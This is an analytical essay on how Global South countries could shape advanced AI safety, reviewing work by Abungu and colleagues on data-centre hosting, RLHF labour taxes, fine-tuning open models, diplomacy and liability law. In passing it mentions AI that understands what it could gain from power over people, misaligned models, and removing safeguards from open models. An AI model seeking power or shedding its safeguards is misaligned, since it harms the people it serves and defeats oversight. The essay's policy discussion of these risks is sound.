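A more direct argument for duties to the unborn starts from ubuntu, an ethic common in southern Africa that honours people's dignity and their relationships in society. On this view, people not yet born already belong to the community and influence what it does. They therefore have dignity, and the state and individuals owe them duties. A related argument is that the living should show gratitude to their ancestors, who looked after an environment that all generations share, by preserving it for those who come later.

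Mbiti wrote a sentence that others have used to explain ubuntu: "I am, because we are; and since we are, therefore I am." But keguro, in *notes from fallow*, points out that it comes from a chapter on ethnic groups and kinship, and that later writers often neglect this context. The context matters because longtermists usually care about all future people equally, while an ethic based on kinship may give more weight to one's own descendants than to strangers'. Extinction would end every family line, so a duty to one's own descendants is enough to oppose it. But that duty does not determine how much the living should sacrifice to make extinction slightly less likely.

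### Should present problems come first?

Many Africans who want to do good see other work as more urgent. Batungwanayo and Martin, of the universities of KwaZulu-Natal and Cape Town, write that the usual messages about AI safety do not address the immediate challenges their continent faces. They accept that AI alignment matters but feel more drawn to global health and development.

A stronger version of their point is that a poor country has few officials who understand AI, and any who study hypothetical future systems have less time for biased loan software or for tools that could help nurses and farmers now. The country probably can't change what an American company builds. Economic growth, better schools and honest courts would make it less vulnerable to most of the risks the paper describes, however AI develops.

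African policymakers often seem to share these priorities. Tech Policy Press' *AGI vs AAI Grassroots Ingenuity and Frugal Innovation Will Shape the Future* describes a summit where participants kept returning to practical uses of AI and policymakers announced a Rwandan hub to deploy it in areas such as health care, agriculture and education. Access is also a matter of fairness. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) argues that a few countries dominate the development and governance of AI, while Africa, Latin America and much of Asia have little part in either. Abungu is one of its twelve authors, so he does not treat access as a distraction from safety.

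Abungu and colleagues concede that poverty, conflict and weak institutions take up much of these countries' attention and money. But they argue that these problems have lasted for decades and will probably last for decades more, so a country that waits until it has solved them will miss the period when it could still influence how developers build highly capable AI. Such AI could also make the same problems worse, by destroying jobs or arming militias.

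*The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate*, an opinion piece in Rwanda's The New Times, similarly argues against waiting until poorer countries have caught up. It notes that AI already influences decisions in education, health care and finance. That is a good reason to study existing AI, but a weaker reason for the separate work on far more capable systems that Abungu and his co-authors want.

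Their point about timing answers the objection that the risk can be dealt with later, but not the objection that the same effort would do more good elsewhere, because they don't estimate what their proposals would cost or how likely the proposals are to change anything. A few specialists studying highly capable AI would cost very little compared with a national health budget, so even a small chance of reducing the danger could justify them. A large diplomatic campaign would take scarce officials away from talks on trade, debt and climate, and would be worthwhile only if AI companies and powerful governments had some reason to listen.

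## How could Global South countries influence whether advanced AI is safe?

Most research on preventing an AI catastrophe concentrates on the United States, China and Europe, where the leading companies are. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (December 2023), equal authors Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan argue that this focus overlooks countries that could matter a good deal. They mainly mean India and Singapore, along with coalitions of other states.

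Abungu and co-authors worry about AI that outperforms the best humans at high-level tasks, makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could gain from power over people. Global South countries might affect its development by hosting the computers that train it, supplying the people who give it feedback, regulating developers who modify openly released models, and bargaining over international rules. These all depend on how companies build AI, which has changed a lot since 2023.

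### Hosting the computers

India was the main example. By 2023 it had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, and the best, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world. Nvidia and the Indian conglomerate Reliance had announced plans for a more powerful one. The authors expected national pride to sustain the funding, and thought India was unlikely to lose access to the best chips.

AIRAWAT was far too small to train a leading model, even then. Its advertised peak for AI work was about 410 petaflops, or 4.1 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Outsiders estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of its peak speed, AIRAWAT would have needed nearly four years for that. India's access to chips was also less secure than it looked. In January 2025 the United States announced caps on exports of advanced chips to most countries, including India, though it dropped the plan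 in May.

The argument about commercial data centres is better. Abungu and colleagues cite an estimate that a site needed at least 10 megawatts to host an AI supercomputer, and that only 325 to 1,400 data centres worldwide were big enough. They infer that several in the Global South qualified, partly from the solar farms that supply them, such as Amazon's 10-megawatt farm in South Africa. But a solar farm's output in full sun doesn't show how much power the data centre uses. Amazon's and Microsoft's plans for more than a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) each in India were better evidence.

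Ten megawatts is now far too low a threshold. Elon Musk's company xAI opened a supercomputer in Memphis in 2024 that had 100,000 Nvidia chips and needed roughly 150 megawatts, and OpenAI planned more than a gigawatt for its site in Abilene, Texas. American companies still do most of their largest training runs at home. But press reports in late 2025 described Alibaba and ByteDance training models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China. The authors had expected distance from users to matter little, because training doesn't require constant exchanges with them. They had also suggested that data protection laws might push companies to train abroad, but export controls turned out to be a stronger reason.

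They propose that governments make anyone using a public supercomputer report large training runs, and pause a run if the model shows dangerous capabilities and signs of misalignment. Private operators would also report large runs and check who their customers are. For foreign companies' data centres, they suggest random inspections, heavy penalties for failing to report, and cooperation with American or international regulators. They concede that American regulation would probably remain the main control on American companies.

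These proposals are sensible but hard for one country to adopt alone. A government competing for a data centre has a reason to promise light regulation, and a company that dislikes the rules can build in a neighbouring country. Once a company has spent billions on a site, it can't easily leave, so the host gains influence over that site, but using that influence risks losing the next investment. Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia would be in a stronger position if they all required the same reports.

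### Raising the price of human feedback

In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The company then trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Abungu and colleagues argue that countries where many of these people work could influence AI development for as long as RLHF stays important.

Their best-known evidence is that OpenAI hired Sama, a firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. Sama reportedly paid its Kenyan labellers about $13 to $16 a day to label harmful text so that OpenAI could filter it out, which is different from judging which of two answers is better. For an important study of RLHF, OpenAI recruited about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI. The authors call these workers' nationalities unclear, but Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up just over a fifth of the 19 whom OpenAI surveyed,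 which supports the authors' case. Anthropic's study, however, used many workers based in the United States.

The paper proposes a higher minimum wage for labellers, compulsory psychological support, and higher taxes on the firms that employ them. These would make RLHF more expensive, which the authors think would raise the barriers to building highly capable AI. Since few governments would willingly tax a useful export industry, they suggest that donors and lenders encourage the taxes through conditions on aid and loans, though this would give donors and lenders more say over the policies of the countries that are supposed to gain influence.

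The authors admit that rich AI companies might simply pay labellers more. If a company employs 1,000 labellers at $15 a day for 250 days a year, its wage bill is $3.75 million. Quadrupling their pay would add $11.25 million, which is very little for a company that spends billions on computing. The company could also move the work to another country.

A price rise large enough to matter could make AI less safe. A model gets most of its knowledge and ability from training that requires enormous computing power but few labellers. The tax would fall mainly on the stage that improves the model's behaviour, so a company might buy less feedback and end up with a model just as capable but worse aligned. Abungu and colleagues assume that companies wouldn't want to deploy severely misaligned models, in which case expensive feedback would delay deployment. But a company under pressure from competitors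 might accept slightly worse behaviour, or use the model internally in the meantime.

The proposal looks better if RLHF mostly makes models seem safe. The authors point out that its partial success lets companies present their models as safe enough to justify building more powerful ones. Making RLHF expensive might then reduce this false reassurance, but only if companies had no cheaper way to get similar results.

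AI developers now have several alternatives to ordinary human labelling. The 2023 paper acknowledged that feedback from AI systems might replace human judgements, but predicted that people would keep a major role. By 2026 developers relied heavily on AI feedback and on automatic checks, such as running a program to see whether it works. They still paid people for their judgement, but increasingly chose programmers, doctors and other specialists. A tax on ordinary labelling would speed up this change, and Kenyans would lose jobs. Better pay and counselling are worth having for the workers' sake, but they are unlikely to prevent a catastrophe.

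### Modifying openly released models

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download the model and fine-tune it, and the company can't take it back. Abungu and colleagues fear that a developer in the Global South could make a powerful open model misaligned, perhaps by accident.

Fine-tuning has become cheap because developers no longer need to change every weight. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze the original weights and train a small addition. For example, a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can represent a change to that grid as the product of two smaller grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together contain only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A later method, QLoRA, also stores the frozen weights less precisely. It cut the memory needed to fine-tune a model with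 65 billion weights from over 780 gigabytes to about 48, which fits on one chip.

Cheap fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make a weak model strong. The paper describes Vicuna, a chatbot that researchers built by training one of Meta's open models on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated its answers at 92% of ChatGPT's quality, but more careful tests showed that such imitations copied the larger model's style better than its knowledge. Orca, which learned from explanations as well as answers, did better. Still, if a released model is capable enough to be dangerous, someone who wants to misuse it only has to remove its safeguards.

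The paper's evidence that people in the Global South could fine-tune AI models is convincing for India and Singapore. A 2023 index ranked India second in the world for AI talent and Singapore third overall. South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya came 55th, 60th and 62nd. But if fine-tuning needs only one chip and some skill, people can do it almost anywhere, so India's rules would prevent only a small part of the danger. They would help most as part of a worldwide effort to leave no country without such rules.

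Abungu and colleagues would require developers who fine-tune the most advanced models to assess the risks and report problems to a government agency. Models about as capable as the leading ones would need built-in monitoring and a controlled release, and the riskiest would need official approval. They accept that this requires well-resourced regulators, and cite tax enforcement as evidence that India and Singapore can run them when they care enough. But tax inspectors can trace money through banks, and a regulator has no obvious way to notice someone fine-tuning a downloaded model at home, so these rules would work mainly on companies that want to sell or publish their models.

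In 2023 the paper's main example of an open developer was Meta. By late 2026 the strongest open models came from Chinese companies and were some months behind the best closed ones. Open release has survived, as the paper expected, but the most important decisions about it are made in China. India or Kenya can influence those decisions only by persuasion or by refusing to use the models.

### Bargaining over international rules

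Abungu and colleagues support their argument about diplomacy with historical examples. Poorer countries won consensus decision-making at the UN's trade and development conference and pressed for fairer treatment under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The paper says these countries "significantly democratized" the treaty, but that is an overstatement, since the five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons.

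The two detailed cases are about climate and patents. Many developing countries argued that cutting emissions would hold back their growth, and that rich countries had caused most of the problem. India, then the world's third-largest emitter, led this argument at the Paris climate talks in 2015. The resulting agreement called for developed countries to lead with absolute cuts across their economies, but only encouraged developing countries to move towards such targets.

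The patent dispute began with a 1994 trade agreement that required at least 20 years of patent protection, including for medicines. As HIV/AIDS spread, South Africa and others argued that public health should come before patents. African countries asked for a special meeting, and in November 2001 World Trade Organization members confirmed that governments could issue compulsory licences. These let another manufacturer make a patented drug without the owner's consent. A 2003 decision let countries that couldn't make the drugs import them.

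These cases show that poor countries can change international rules, but both victories loosened the obligations on developing countries. AI safety requires tighter obligations on rich companies, which are harder to win. India also had leverage in Paris because no climate agreement could work without a country that emitted so much. It has no comparable leverage in AI while other countries build the leading models.

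The cases fit the authors' main worry better than their hopes. If Global South governments come to believe that they need highly capable AI to develop, they might support weak international rules, relax data protection, and keep labour laws loose to attract AI developers. The authors find early signs of this belief in a 2018 report by the consultancy Access Partnership and the University of Pretoria. The report cited a forecast that AI could double growth rates in countries like the United States and China by 2035, and argued that even a fraction of that would transform African economies. The authors want training conferences where officials can learn about the dangers of AI as well as the benefits.

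### Acting beyond their own borders

The 2023 proposals mostly concern how companies build AI. In their 2024 paper, Abungu and colleagues explain why a government can't protect its people just by regulating how they use AI. If a model is available over the internet, people can get around a block with a virtual private network, as they do in China. A government could try to restrict the computing that runs the model, but it may not know which data centres to target, and those data centres may be abroad.

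The authors also wrote that, as far as they knew, no regulator in the Global South had yet investigated the use of AI in its society. Brazil was close to an exception, because in July 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data. It let Meta resume only after the company agreed to give users clearer notice and an easier way to object. A large market can therefore influence how a foreign company trains its models, though a small one would have more trouble.

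The paper makes three recommendations:

- appoint expert study groups on highly capable AI specifically, not just AI in general;
- address its risks in national and regional policy, and eventually in law;
- form coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments to consider the effects on the Global South.

Study groups are the easiest to start, and governments need their advice before they can use the other options well. Coalitions could achieve the most, but the paper doesn't say what they should offer or threaten. Common rules for data centres or access to large markets would give coalitions something to bargain with.

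Abungu has also suggested using human rights law against the United States. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges states to protect life. The UN committee that interprets it says states must protect people, even those abroad, from foreseeable threats posed by companies based in their territory. The United States allows other states to bring complaints against it, so one of them could argue that its failure to regulate AI breaches this duty. But the committee can only make recommendations, and the United States disputes its interpretation, so a complaint could at most embarrass the country. Abungu thought that might still help, but recognised that it could antagonise American policymakers.

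### Making developers pay for harm

Liability law is another way to influence developers, because the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to be careful. Abungu's main published work on it is *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should...*, an EA Forum post, probably from 2024, that he seems to have written with Iradukunda. The post opposes strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm however careful they were. It favors fault-based liability, under which a developer pays only if it broke a duty, but with the burden of proof reversed so that the developer has to show it wasn't at fault.

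They think strict liability would be unfair because nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave. They compare it with indirect discrimination, where most legal systems let the accused justify a practice before a court finds them liable. Abungu's 2022 article showed how hard that stage can be for claimants who can't inspect the algorithm. Reversing the burden of proof would help, since the developer has the records.

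Weil argues the opposite in *Your AI Breaks It?*. The law already makes people pay for harm from blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, even if they took precautions, and he wants it to treat frontier AI similarly. Abungu and his co-author reply that those dangers are familiar and widely acknowledged, while experts still disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. But the shortage of past disasters is a poor reason to delay such a rule if the first one could be enormous.

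Their political argument is that strict liability had less than a 15% chance of success, and that campaigners should choose proposals with more than a 40% chance. They cited the European Union's draft AI Liability Directive, which proposed a mild version of fault-based liability. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the draft, so even modest proposals can fail.

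The post uses airline accidents as its model. Under the Montreal Convention, however, airlines are strictly liable for a passenger's death or injury up to a fixed sum. Above that sum, they can avoid liability by proving they weren't at fault. This combination would suit AI fairly well. A practising lawyer pointed out in a comment on the post that someone who lost $50,000 to $100,000 because of an AI system couldn't afford to argue about fault in such a complicated field. Strict liability for smaller claims would solve this problem, and developers could still defend themselves against larger ones.

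No form of compensation works well for a catastrophe, which could bankrupt the developer or kill the claimants. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability can even be counterproductive, because society depends on developers to discover the risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to investigate AI before it causes harm. Another commenter warned that strict liability might discourage companies from disclosing dangerous capabilities. Abungu agreed, and said something similar was already happening with reports of cybersecurity incidents.

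The post mainly discusses American and European law, and doesn't explain how a Kenyan victim would sue a company in California. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke argues that the current patchwork of rules can create and worsen harms across borders, and considers whether the UN could coordinate a response. Raqda Sayidali, a co-author of the 2024 paper, now researches liability at ILINA. Her work includes an analysis of *Garcia v Character Technologies*, an American lawsuit against a chatbot company, according to the Tech Policy Press page *Raqda Sayidali*.

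### Does everyone need a seat at the table?

Abungu and colleagues want Global South countries included in international talks on AI from the start. They argue that governments that have to fight for a voice will distrust the result and may not support it. Excluding them could also anger people in rich countries, including large immigrant communities. The research institute GovAI has published a similar case, which ties inclusion to the success of international rules as well as to fairness, but it isn't independent support because Adan wrote it.

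The main objection is that a few AI-producing states could agree faster. A deal between the United States and China could set training rules for nearly all of the most capable models, while a conference of more than 190 countries might argue for years. The consensus rule praised in the 2023 paper would let any one country block a decision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better precedent for speed, since the United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of it before other countries joined.

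This is a good reason to let the producers start, but not to exclude everyone else. If Chinese companies can train models in Malaysia, an agreement that ignores Malaysia doesn't cover everywhere they can train them. Small groups can also include a few poorer countries. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in 2024 with ten members, including Kenya and Singapore.

Global South countries have more forums to speak in than they did in 2023, though there is no evidence that Abungu's papers brought this about. In February 2026 India became the first of them to host one of the global AI summits that Britain started. India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit, whereas Britain had used the name AI Safety Summit, and strongly emphasized development. Hosting gave India influence over the agenda, but it didn't use it to put catastrophic risk first.

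In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel assesses evidence but doesn't prescribe policy, and neither body can bind a company or a state. The dialogue does give researchers from poorer countries a chance to speak. For example, Research ICT Africa's *AI governance* page records that Pria Chetty delivered a statement to it in 2026.

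African participation is still limited. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action*, an account of a roundtable that Malonza co-moderated, describes frustration at the gap between global AI development and African involvement, but also optimism about cooperation. Kenya's African AI safety initiative began only in September 2026, so it doesn't have much of a record yet. Segun and colleagues want the African Union to hold a yearly forum on AI safety and security, where governments could align their policies and coordinate their responses. The forum would be a good place for African countries to agree on what they will require from companies that want to build data centres on the continent.
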